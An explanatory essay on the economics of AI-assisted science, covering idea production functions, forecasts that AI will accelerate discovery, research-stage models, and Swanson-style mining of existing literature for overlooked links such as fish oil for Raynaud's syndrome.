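# Could AI speed up basic science, get more from existing discoveries, and use up the easily found ideas?

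## Basic research, applied research and the supply of ideas

Research produces ideas, and economists credit ideas with much of the long rise in living standards. In *Growth and Ideas*, the economist Charles Jones (2004) uses figures showing that income per person in the United States rose from about $1,800 in 1850 to $33,000 at the start of this century. Jones counts penicillin, the transistor and the standard method for copying strands of DNA among the ideas behind that rise. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps produce such ideas, but people disagree about how fast it can help anyone discover how nature works, how much value still lies in old discoveries, and whether good ideas run short as people find them.

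### Two kinds of research

Statistical offices sort research by its purpose, and most follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The manual defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work to understand how something behaves, with no particular use in view. Applied research is also original work, but it has a particular practical aim. A third category, experimental development, draws on both to make new products and processes or improve old ones.

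Work on polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, shows how basic research, applied research and development differ. A chemist who studies a class of polymer-forming reactions under various conditions is doing basic research. One who adjusts a single reaction until it yields a polymer of a certain strength is doing applied research, and scaling that reaction up from the laboratory bench is development. In practice the categories often overlap. The search for a treatment in an epidemic may be both basic and applied, and the OECD has an intermediate category, "oriented basic research", for work with a general direction, such as saving energy, but no specific use. Figures for spending on basic research therefore depend partly on judgements about how to classify the work.

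Basic research can lead to uses far removed from its original subject. In 1917 Albert Einstein worked out that light of the right wavelength can prompt an excited atom to give off more light of the same kind. His work was about the theory of atoms and radiation and proposed no device. In the early 1950s the physicist Charles Townes, who wanted shorter waves for studying molecules, built a microwave amplifier on the same principle, and in 1960 Theodore Maiman built a working version for visible light, the laser. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) dates the laser's use in printers to 1969, in fibre-optic communications to 1970, in bar-code scanners to 1974, in surgery to correct eyesight to 1987 and in DVD players to 1995, 78 years after Einstein's paper. (It dates the laser itself to 1964, four years late.)

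Supermarkets and eye surgeons benefited from physics research they had not paid for. Economists call this a spillover, meaning a benefit that goes to people who neither paid for the research nor did it.

### Why an idea is hard to sell

Spillovers can be so large because sharing an idea does not use it up. Only one person can drive a car at a time, but any number of factories can use its design. Economists call goods like the design nonrivalrous. Jones quotes Thomas Jefferson, who in 1813 compared passing on an idea to lighting one taper from another, which gives the second person light without taking any from the first. Unlike ideas, the people who understand them are rivalrous, since a scientist who is busy with one project cannot work on another at the same time.

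It is hard to profit from an idea that everybody can use at no extra cost. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2007), a textbook chapter that shares its title with the earlier work, gives the example of an antibiotic that costs $800 million to develop and then $10 a dose to make. Competition would push the price down to $10, which covers production but none of the $800 million, so a firm that expects this never starts the research. A patent solves the problem by letting the inventor charge more than $10 for some years, but patients who would have paid $10 and cannot pay the higher price go without a drug that already exists.

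Patents also work less well than this example suggests. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) points out that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for nothing. Suppose tests show that some metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason is using the discovery and ought to pay for it. So should another inventor who examines chemically related metals because of it, and so should anyone who profits from what that inventor finds. No patent law could cover all these uses. Research is also risky, and a firm can hardly insure against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed.

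Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will spend too little on research, especially basic research, because its results are useful mainly as an input to other people's inventive work. The firm that paid for the research can profit only by keeping the results from those people, which slows invention elsewhere. People also use an existing discovery less than they could, to the extent that its owner succeeds in charging for it.

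Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", with more emphasis on how broadly a firm could use the results. Successful basic research often has practical value in many fields, and a firm that works in only one or two of them captures little of it. A firm with many lines of business should therefore be more willing to pay for such research. Nelson's example was Du Pont, which let Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no product in mind, reasoning that a company like Du Pont could probably use any breakthrough in the new chemistry. Carothers's work led to nylon.

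Akcigit and colleagues checked this against the research spending of French firms from 2000 to 2006 and found that the share going to basic research does rise with the range of a firm's activities. They then fitted a model of the whole economy to the data. In the model, firms ignore 68% of the spillovers from basic research to other industries, and the best policy is a subsidy of 49% for basic research and 11% for applied research. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that applied research mostly helps the industry that does it. The result agrees with Arrow and Nelson on basic research but differs from Arrow on applied research, because firms in the model do too much of it without government intervention.

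Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of the original paper nearly fifty years later but corrected some of it. Nelson and Arrow had both assumed that nobody could patent a scientific finding, but an American court had upheld a patent on purified human adrenaline early in the twentieth century, and by 2006 the patent office was also granting patents on isolated genes. (The US Supreme Court ruled out patents on isolated natural DNA in 2013.) Nelson had also come to think it misleading to explain universities as a remedy for market failure, since they have their own traditions and reasons for doing science.

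### From science to technology, and back

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the American government's wartime research office, made the best-known argument for public funding of basic research in a 1945 report to the President on postwar research. *Science The Endless Frontier* described basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends" and as the "pacemaker of technological progress". He argued that it builds up a fund of "scientific capital" from which all practical applications draw. Bush thought industry would readily apply new knowledge, but that commercial pressure would keep companies from producing much of it. In 1930 American industry and government, whose research was almost all applied, spent six times as much on research as universities and research institutes did, and by 1940 they spent nearly ten times as much.

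Readers took from the report what became known as the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to production. The political scientist Donald Stokes attacked this model in his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant* and summarized his argument in a lecture, *Completing the Bush Model*.

Part of the objection is that the same research can have both basic and applied motives. Louis Pasteur wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the deepest level, and to use that understanding to protect silkworms and sheep from disease, treat people with rabies, and improve wine and vinegar. He therefore belongs at both ends of a line that runs from basic to applied. Stokes instead asked whether a researcher seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether considerations of use inspire the work. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom meets only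 the first criterion, Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting only the second, and Pasteur's both. Stokes called work that meets both "use-inspired basic research".

Applied work can also lead to basic research. Irving Langmuir became curious about the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric was manufacturing. No scientist had seen such surfaces before industry made them. His work on their physics won him a Nobel Prize and gave the company valuable patents. Nelson tells a similar story about the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, so Shockley went back to the theory of semiconductors to understand why.

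None of this refutes the case for public funding, and some discoveries did follow Bush's path. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, for example, came before radio. But research does not always follow that order. The OECD now warns readers that its three categories are not a sequence, and Nelson, who once partly believed that basic scientists ignore practical problems, came to agree with Stokes. In two surveys that Nelson cites, industrial research managers named the academic fields that had helped them most, and most of those fields were of Pasteur's kind. On the linear model, AI could not improve technology for long without first speeding up basic research. If Stokes is right, advances in engineering can also lead to new basic science.

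### An equation for new ideas

Growth economists describe the supply of ideas with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the research effort and the stock of existing ideas. A general form is

dA/dt = a·S^λ·A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. When the constant a is higher, the same effort and stock produce more new ideas.

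The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. When two teams race to the same result, the slower one adds nothing to the stock of ideas. If λ is 1, nobody's work overlaps and twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers find only about 41% more.

The exponent φ (phi) combines two opposing effects. Past ideas help researchers find new ones, which Jones calls the standing on shoulders effect. But people may also find the obvious ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find, just as each catch from a pond of 100 fish makes the next one harder. This second effect is called depletion, or "fishing out". The exponent is positive when the first effect is stronger and negative when depletion is stronger. A φ of zero could mean that neither effect exists or that both are strong and cancel out.

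Living standards depend more on the percentage growth of A than on the number of new ideas. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of a·S^λ/A^(1−φ). As long as φ is below 1, a constant research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth. For example, if φ = 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples, the same researchers find twice as many new ideas a year, but the stock grows at half its former rate. Economists usually define research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort, so the fall in productivity that many estimates report does not prove that φ is negative.

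Ideas grow at a steady rate only if S^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ). If research effort grows at a rate n, that steady rate is λn/(1−φ). With λ = 1 and effort growing by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year when φ is 0.5 and by 0.5% a year when φ is −1. The steady rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its size. This is why long-run growth in Jones's (1995) *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* depends on factors such as population growth, which economists usually take as given.

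If AI doubles research effort once and for all and φ is below 1, growth jumps and then falls back towards its old rate, but the stock of ideas ends up permanently larger than it would have been. With λ = 1, it is four times as large when φ is 0.5, and about 1.4 times as large when φ is −1. This one-time rise is a level effect, whereas a growth effect is a lasting rise in how fast the stock grows. One way to get a growth effect is for φ to equal 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, where a bigger research effort means permanently faster growth. Jones found that this prediction did not fit the record of the industrialised countries. The other way is for research effort itself to grow faster year after year, which AI might achieve if its contribution kept compounding.

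The equation doesn't account for whether ideas are used. In the simple economy that Jones builds around it, output depends on the whole stock of ideas, A, as if everyone put each idea to work on the day it was discovered. The model therefore treats a finding that sits unread in a journal the same way as a widely used invention such as the transistor.

### Three claims about AI

It is therefore worth separating three claims that often travel together.

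1. AI can speed up basic research whose results others then apply. In the equation, S or a goes up.
2. AI can draw more value from discoveries that people have already made. This could happen with A standing still.
3. Faster discovery and fuller use would use up the ideas that are easy to find. This is a claim about the depletion inside φ, and it would hold whether the extra speed came from AI or from hiring more scientists.

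Polymer chemistry again shows how each of the three claims could be true alone. If AI found new classes of reaction twice as fast as before, each class led to others, and industry already made full use of all the known ones, only the first claim would be true. If AI found no new reactions, but found that one from a forgotten 1970s paper would make a better pipe lining, and each new use led to another that was just as easy to find, only the second would be true. Only the third would be true if AI didn't help chemists at all, nearly all the reactions that work at room temperature were already known, and the remaining ones needed years of work each. A faster search would then only bring chemists to the hard reactions sooner.

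## The view that AI will greatly speed up fundamental discovery

The argument that AI will greatly speed up fundamental discovery starts from a shortage of researchers. People take decades to train, and only some of them are good at research. If AI could do a researcher's work, companies could run as many copies as their computers allowed. Each copy would learn a field much faster than a student does and could search through more possibilities than people ever could, and its discoveries would help with later ones. Any of these premises could be false even if the others were true, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

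### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that "powerful AI" would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his demanding definition of it: a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct experiments, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought then that it might be one or two years away, or considerably more. Nobody can yet check the 5-to-10-year forecast against events, so for now readers can judge it only on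 its reasoning.

That reasoning starts from a guess that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are broad techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Amodei thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many began as small projects that others thought unpromising, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

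A tenfold rise in these discoveries would not by itself make biology progress ten times as fast. If they accounted for half of that progress and the other half kept its old pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. Amodei reaches a tenfold speedup by assuming that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

He also argues that scientists could have made some of these discoveries years earlier, but his main example is weaker than it looks. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. But in 1987 they had found only an unexplained pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. They did not show that it protects bacteria against viruses until 2007, and a team turned it into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. A cleverer reader of the 1987 paper might have guessed some of this sooner,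 but would still have needed the experiments.

Amodei accepts that the need for experiments limits how much AI can speed up discovery. He compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are of little use without planes. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because cells take time to grow and some discoveries must wait for others. Economists who study slow steps in research think these limits will slow progress much more than he does. Amodei describes his predictions as guesses.

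### More researchers, and less time to train them

Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026) that AI can add researchers without lowering their average ability. He points out that the ablest people tend to go into research first, so a country that trains ten times as many scientists gets worse ones on average. He cites Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate that the expansion of American research lowered researchers' average ability by between 37% and 53%, and who attribute a substantial part of the fall in American research productivity to this decline. Copies of an AI model are all as able as the original, and getting more of them takes only more chips and data centres.

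Copies of one model may tend to try the same approaches, though. If a million copies did, λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, could be well below 1. At a λ of 0.5, a million times the effort would produce only a thousand times as many ideas. Smith proposes giving the copies different questions. That should limit duplication as long as there are enough questions worth asking.

Smith's other argument concerns the burden of knowledge, the growing time a researcher needs to learn a field before adding to it. "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'", a 2009 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who studies growth), sets out the idea. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must either study for longer or learn a narrower part of their field, and narrow specialists need to work in teams. Jones found signs of this in American patent records, where inventors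 over time became older at their first patent, specialised more and worked in bigger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields that built on more earlier knowledge. The age at first invention hardly differed between fields, which fits Jones's model if people in fields with more to learn narrow their studies instead of lengthening them.

These trends could also have other causes. Cheaper travel and communication make teams easier to run, and some experiments now need equipment that no single person could operate. But if the burden of knowledge is even part of the explanation, AI could make new ideas easier to find by reading faster than people, who take a long time to reach the edge of a field. Faster reading doesn't solve depletion, which makes ideas harder to find because the easy ones have already been found.

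Smith thinks AI removes the burden entirely, since it can quickly take in a whole literature and show scientists where the edge of their field is. That seems too strong. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *AI in Science* that tools for digesting papers also help people produce more papers for everyone else to digest. Much of what a scientist learns also isn't in papers. A student, for example, learns to keep a cell culture alive by doing it next to someone who knows how.

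Fourie reports in *AI and the Research Team* that AI use has so far been associated with larger research teams. One might expect smaller teams if AI were lifting the burden. Fourie also notes that in mathematics, individuals working with AI now produce research-grade results, and offers a model that accounts for both findings. AI makes projects cheaper to carry out, so a laboratory takes on more of them, but it also takes over tasks that team members used to do. Teams can therefore grow at first and shrink later. If this model is right, today's larger teams are weak evidence against Smith's view.

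### An invention that helps to make others

Cheap researchers would be valuable in any field, and economists have a further reason to treat AI differently from most new technology. It comes from Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn in the 1950s. Hybrid corn was a way of breeding new varieties to suit each region rather than a single variety, and Griliches called it the invention of a method of inventing.

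In "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation" (2019), Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied this idea to AI. A better welding robot mostly lets a factory make more cars, but deep learning, which trains large networks on examples until they can make predictions about new cases, might help researchers in many fields find things they could not have found otherwise. Cockburn and colleagues found a marked shift in publication records after 2009 towards research on applying deep learning.

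Forecasts of economic growth depend heavily on whether AI is a method of invention. Agrawal and colleagues compare the work of two economists, Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55% in total over ten years. He counted the gains from AI doing existing tasks more cheaply and left out changes to science, which he thought unlikely to be large within that period. In the same year, Jones considered a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which machines produced ideas and AI raised growth to perhaps 10% a year.

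### Four stages of research

Agrawal and colleagues built a model to show where in research AI could greatly speed up discovery. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to test, and testing it. For example, a team looking for a drug might start from a protein that malfunctions in a disease. The team's idea would be a kind of small molecule that could bind to the protein. They would then design particular molecules of that kind and test whether any of them binds.

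Each stage has its own measure of productivity, which the authors write as α, β, γ and δ. Here α is the chance that the team finds a question in a given period. The chance of finding a usable idea is β multiplied by A, the stock of existing ideas, since new ideas combine old ones. The third measure, γ, is the chance that a test of a proposed design succeeds, and δ is the number of tests one scientist can run. Multiplying these together gives the number of new ideas per scientist, and dividing that by A gives

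ω = α·β·γ·δ

where ω is research productivity. Suppose AI doubles the first three terms and leaves testing as slow as before. Productivity then rises eightfold, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8. With made-up starting values, it would look like this:

| Stage | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Chance of finding one in a month | 20% | 40% |
| Idea | Chance of finding one that might answer it | 10% | 20% |
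| Design | Chance that a test succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Testing | Tests per scientist per month | 5 | 5 |
| Result | Successes per 1,000 scientists per month | 1 | 8 |

The evidence that AI can help is strongest for design. Chemists estimate that there are about 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, far too many to test one by one. An AI model trained on known molecules can predict which others are worth testing. Researchers at McMaster University and MIT used such a model to find abaucin, which kills a bacterium that causes hard-to-treat infections. Another model, GNoME, predicted that about 380,000 previously unknown crystals would be stable, out of more than two million candidates.

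Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given three conditions for AI to succeed on a scientific problem. The space of possible answers must be too large to search exhaustively, there must be a clear measure of a good answer, and there must be enough real or simulated data to train on. Predicting the shapes of proteins, the problem DeepMind's AlphaFold worked on, met all three. The "Hassabis hypothesis", as Agrawal and colleagues call it, is that a great many unsolved problems also meet these conditions.

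Success is easier to measure in applied research than in basic research. Someone who wants a molecule that binds to a protein can say in advance what a good answer looks like, but someone who wants to know why a material behaves strangely often can't. Results in drug design are therefore only indirect evidence that AI will speed up basic research, unless the AI designs a new tool for basic researchers.

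AI has also helped researchers find questions. A defendant's face strongly predicts whether an American judge will order detention before trial, but nobody knew which features mattered. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan had an algorithm alter mug shots to make release more likely, then asked people what had changed. People noticed that the altered faces looked better groomed, which is unsurprising, and also fuller, which they would probably not have spotted by looking through thousands of photographs. Their descriptions of the pattern the algorithm had found gave the researchers a hypothesis to test.

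### What the multiplication assumes

The eightfold gain depends on generous assumptions, most importantly that testers have time to spare. Agrawal and colleagues assume that each team has enough scientists to run every test, even if it finds a new question and a new idea in every period. In the example above, a team has something to test in only 2% of months before AI and 8% afterwards, so the extra questions and ideas give idle people something to do. In a laboratory that already has a queue of ideas to test, more questions and ideas would only make the queue longer. Better designs would still make each test succeed twice as often, so productivity would double instead of rising eightfold.

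The gains also can't keep multiplying indefinitely, because three of the four terms are probabilities, which can't exceed 1. A team that already finds a good question in most months can't double that rate. The model counts every success equally, so it wouldn't reflect a drop in importance if AI produced more discoveries but less important ones.

The model's idea stage includes the premise that discoveries lead to further discoveries. Ten existing ideas can form 1,023 different combinations, and twenty can form more than a million. If researchers could examine even a fixed share of these, the number of new ideas would explode. To avoid this, the paper assumes that people can search only about 0.69 combinations per existing idea, or about 7 of the 1,023 and 14 of the million. The chance of finding a new idea is then proportional to A, the number of existing ideas. The paper acknowledges that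 it chose strong assumptions to get this proportionality, because it makes the model match Paul Romer's.

If φ is 1, as in Romer's model, an eightfold rise in productivity makes ideas grow eight times as fast for ever. If φ is below 1, as Charles Jones's evidence suggests, the same rise speeds up growth only temporarily. The stock of ideas would end up 64 times as large as it would otherwise have been if φ is 0.5, or about 2.8 times as large if φ is −1. Those gains could still be huge, but we cannot use the model to predict which outcome will occur, because φ is one of its assumptions.

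### Judgment where data are scarce

Agrawal and colleagues do not expect AI to replace scientists. They think models do best at interpolation, filling in gaps between examples they have already seen, and that people will keep an advantage where there are few examples. There, scientists rely on judgment, which Agrawal and colleagues define as the ability to evaluate what actual and possible states of the world mean in practice and for our values. Judgment includes noticing a useful analogy, guessing at a cause and deciding which of several surprising results is worth a year's work. They therefore expect AI to speed up data-rich biology more than theoretical physics.

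Their best example comes from chemistry. Richard Robson wondered whether metal ions and four-armed molecules might link up in the same pattern as the carbon atoms in diamond. Most chemists would have expected a tangle, but Robson got an orderly crystal full of large cavities. It was the start of a new class of materials called metal-organic frameworks, and he shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech have since used 40 million simulations to train a model that screens these frameworks for ones that could take carbon dioxide out of the air. Critics told the *Financial Times* that the model's candidates had trouble binding the gas. One of the scientists replied that the team had been trying out techniques and had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. Either way, the model was searching a class of materials that began with Robson's good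 guess.

This shows that human judgment mattered in the past, but not that AI will continue to lack it. The paper calls the importance of human judgment a working assumption for roughly the next ten years, and some of its own evidence points the other way. It cites ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from two or three examples, which leaves very little to interpolate from. Leading models scored no more than about 9% in early 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% by the end of that year. On a harder version, scores rose from low single digits in 2025 to 54.2% by January 2026, compared with 60% for the average person. The paper still predicts that a gap will persist across the whole range of scientific work.

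AI has since gone further in mathematics than they expected. In March 2026 they wrote that a mathematician must still be the "primary architect" who guides AI through the possible proofs. Six months later, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?". This result is hard to describe as filling in gaps between known examples.

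Even so, a computer can check a mathematical proof in full, which is not possible for most scientific theories. To test a new theory of superconductivity, for example, someone has to decide which experiment would settle whether it is true. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, observes that models seem most capable in fields where even the hardest questions have verifiable answers, and that AI companies train them by rewarding such answers. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI can find original ideas, but weaker evidence that it can choose well when feedback is slow or ambiguous.

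### Einstein's problem

Hassabis proposed a test of roughly this ability in February 2026, during a *Fireside Chat* at the Indian Institute of Science. He suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He meant this as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and said the AI systems available in early 2026 would clearly fail it. He also said that taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, is probably the hardest part of science for a machine to copy.

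The test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because many of the ingredients were in print by 1911. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need. A model with access to this work would still have to recognise which of many open problems mattered and build a theory around them with almost no new data.

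The test is also hard to run properly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on historical text, and tests it and similar models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model that can recall an event from after its cutoff date must have seen later text. The results are generally consistent with the models' cutoffs on one measure, which is how improbable the models rate descriptions of later events, but that measure cannot rule out leaks. A small leak could invalidate Hassabis's test, since one stray paragraph on curved space might give away the answer. A failure would also be ambiguous, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, and a model might fail for lack of training data.

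If an AI passed the test, that would be striking evidence for the optimists, but their view does not depend on it, because very little basic research resembles the discovery of general relativity. Amodei's forecast rests mainly on new techniques in biology, and a system that could not have discovered general relativity might still find many of those. The test bears more directly on whether AI could open up entirely new fields, as Robson did, or would mostly speed up work in existing ones.

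The day after the talk, Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). By October, he expected it within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's "'It's Soon'".

### Forecasts from people who sell AI

Several of the boldest forecasts come from people who run AI companies. Besides Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. Hassabis thinks AI could cut drug development from ten years to months or weeks, and DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs with AI. Agrawal and colleagues think it reasonable to discount such views, because these leaders may be too optimistic by temperament and because optimism helps them raise money.

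Money can also influence forecasts by people outside the companies. For example, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall argues in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that academics might soon generate a hundred times as much knowledge. The essay is part of a series that OpenAI paid for, although the publishing institute kept editorial control.

The forecasts could still be right. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, and Amodei gives reasons that readers can check, including the example of CRISPR. The bigger problem may be that the public hears about a selective set of results. Mol notes that solving hard scientific problems helps AI companies impress investors, so they have good reason to choose problems that suit their models and to announce the successes.

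Much of the recent evidence in Smith's essay comes from AI companies' announcements, including early and still largely preclinical results from Anthropic's work with six drug developers, a possible treatment for neurodegenerative disease from OpenAI, and advances in fusion reactor design that Google credits to its Gemini model. Smith calls these efforts "very minor" and "preliminary", and bases his prediction of a golden age mainly on the arguments about numbers and training time. He expects the golden age to last for decades, but allows that AI might eventually run into diminishing returns too.

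## The view that much value lies unused in existing discoveries

AI could also help people get more from what scientists have already found. A discovery can go to waste because two groups each publish half of an argument and nobody joins the halves. It can also have a second use that nobody has thought of, or people can know that it works and still not use it. Nearly all the recent evidence about AI concerns new uses for known drugs.

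A confirmed link between two old findings and a new use for an old drug are both new ideas, so each adds a little to the stock of ideas. Wider adoption of something that already works can do just as much good without adding a new idea.

### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called undiscovered public knowledge, meaning conclusions that follow from published findings that nobody has yet combined. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) explains that Swanson looked for pairs of research literatures with no articles in common, whose authors were unaware of one another. If papers in one literature show that A affects B, and papers in the other show that B affects C, then A may affect C.

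Swanson's best-known case concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold and the fingers turn white and numb. The argument went roughly like this:

1. Raynaud's is C. Papers about it reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, stuck together too easily.
2. Thick blood and sticky platelets are B. A separate set of papers reported that eating fish oil makes blood flow more easily and platelets less sticky, so fish oil is A.
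3. Nobody had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's.
4. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

The argument could have been wrong, because fish oil might change the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing it. Only a trial could settle the question, and doctors at Albany Medical College soon ran one. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. They then cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop.

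In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease. Among those in whom doctors had triggered an attack at the start, five of 11 on fish oil had no attack at one of the follow-up visits, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease, such as scleroderma, did not benefit.

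In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took an early report of this trial as support for the method. That is reasonable, but the support is weak. The difference in attacks is about four patients, and the doctors made enough comparisons that one or two might have looked favorable by chance. The trial's published summary cites the known effects of fish oil on blood vessels as the reason for the trial and does not mention Swanson, so the doctors may have had the idea on their own. Fish oil also never became the standard treatment, and doctors usually start with drugs that relax the blood vessels.

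Swanson later connected other pairs, including magnesium and migraine, and other researchers built software to automate the search. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who develop such tools, wrote in an essay for the OECD that a handful of research groups had together published about 25 specific hypotheses, some of which experiments later confirmed. That is a small number for more than three decades. The software may have been too crude, in which case modern AI should do much better, or good overlooked links may be rarer than the fish-oil story suggests.

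### Half a million pairs

There are plenty of links to check. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this fact in a 1998 paper, "Recombinant Growth". In the theory, new ideas come from recombining existing ones, much as plant breeders cross one variety with another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats one of Weitzman's examples, in which Thomas Edison got the idea for an electric lighting network for homes by combining his own lamp with the existing system for distributing gas.

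Even the pairs and triples alone soon run into the millions:

| Findings | Possible pairs | Possible triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 167 billion |

A laboratory that tested 50 pairs a year would need almost 10,000 years to test every pair from 1,000 findings. If it made one new finding along the way, it would have another 1,000 pairs to test. Weitzman concluded that growth may ultimately depend on how many possible ideas people can develop into something usable, since possible ideas are so plentiful. The good pairs in a fixed set of findings would eventually run out, but unless they are extremely rare, people will run short of time to judge and test them long before that.

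AI can reduce the work of judging the pairs by ranking them. One method is to extract claims such as "fish oil thins the blood" from millions of papers, join them into a network, and predict which missing connections are likely to be real. Another method compares the contexts in which words appear. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that used papers on materials to turn each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. A material whose numbers are close to those for "thermoelectric" may be good at turning heat into electricity, even if no paper reports testing it for that. Newer systems use language models to read the papers and generate hypotheses, along with arguments about which is best.

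### When most plausible links are false

Plausible links are easy to generate and mostly false, and better ranking will not change that. But a list of them can still be very useful.

Suppose 500 of the 499,500 pairs are real. A laboratory that picked pairs at random would need about 1,000 tests to find one of them. Now suppose an AI model accepts 90% of the real pairs and only 1% of the false ones. Its list would contain 450 real pairs and 4,990 false ones, so about 92% of its suggestions would be wrong, but the laboratory would need only about 12 tests to find a real pair. If a test in a dish costs $1,000, the model reduces the cost of finding a real pair from about $1 million to about $12,000. If the only useful test is a $10 million clinical trial, finding one still costs about $120 million.

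The number of laboratory tests needed for each success depends on how often the model accepts a false pair. If it accepted 10% of false pairs, the laboratory would need about 112 tests per success. Errors in the papers also compound along a chain. If 70% of published links were correct and the errors were independent, both links in an A–B–C argument would be correct only 49% of the time, and even then the conclusion might not follow.

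Smalheiser and colleagues also point out that the safest suggestions tend to be the least interesting. Dexamethasone, a steroid, helps patients with COVID-19, so similar steroids probably help too, but any specialist could have guessed that. The further a hypothesis is from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. Ranking by probability alone would therefore put obvious ideas at the top. They would prefer software that also learns what scientists find interesting, though scientists' interests are part of the reason the fish-oil link went unnoticed.

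### Whether firms would look far afield

Even with a good ranking, someone has to choose between safe combinations of similar ideas and risky combinations of distant ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models mathematically how firms would make that choice as AI takes over more of their research.

In the model, a firm that succeeds gets a monopoly until the next innovator displaces it. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring in more money when they do. AI raises the chance of success for all combinations, and proportionally most for distant ones, which gives firms a reason to try more of them. But AI also helps their rivals. A distant success creates more opportunities for other firms, so the firm that made it can expect to lose its monopoly sooner.

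Some made-up numbers show how the second effect can win:

| | Chance of success | Profit per year | Years before a rival takes over | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ideas, before AI | 20% | $1 million | 10 | $2.0 million |
| Distant ideas, before AI | 5% | $6 million | 8 | $2.4 million |
| Similar ideas, with AI | 30% | $1 million | 5 | $1.5 million |
| Distant ideas, with AI | 10% | $6 million | 2 | $1.2 million |

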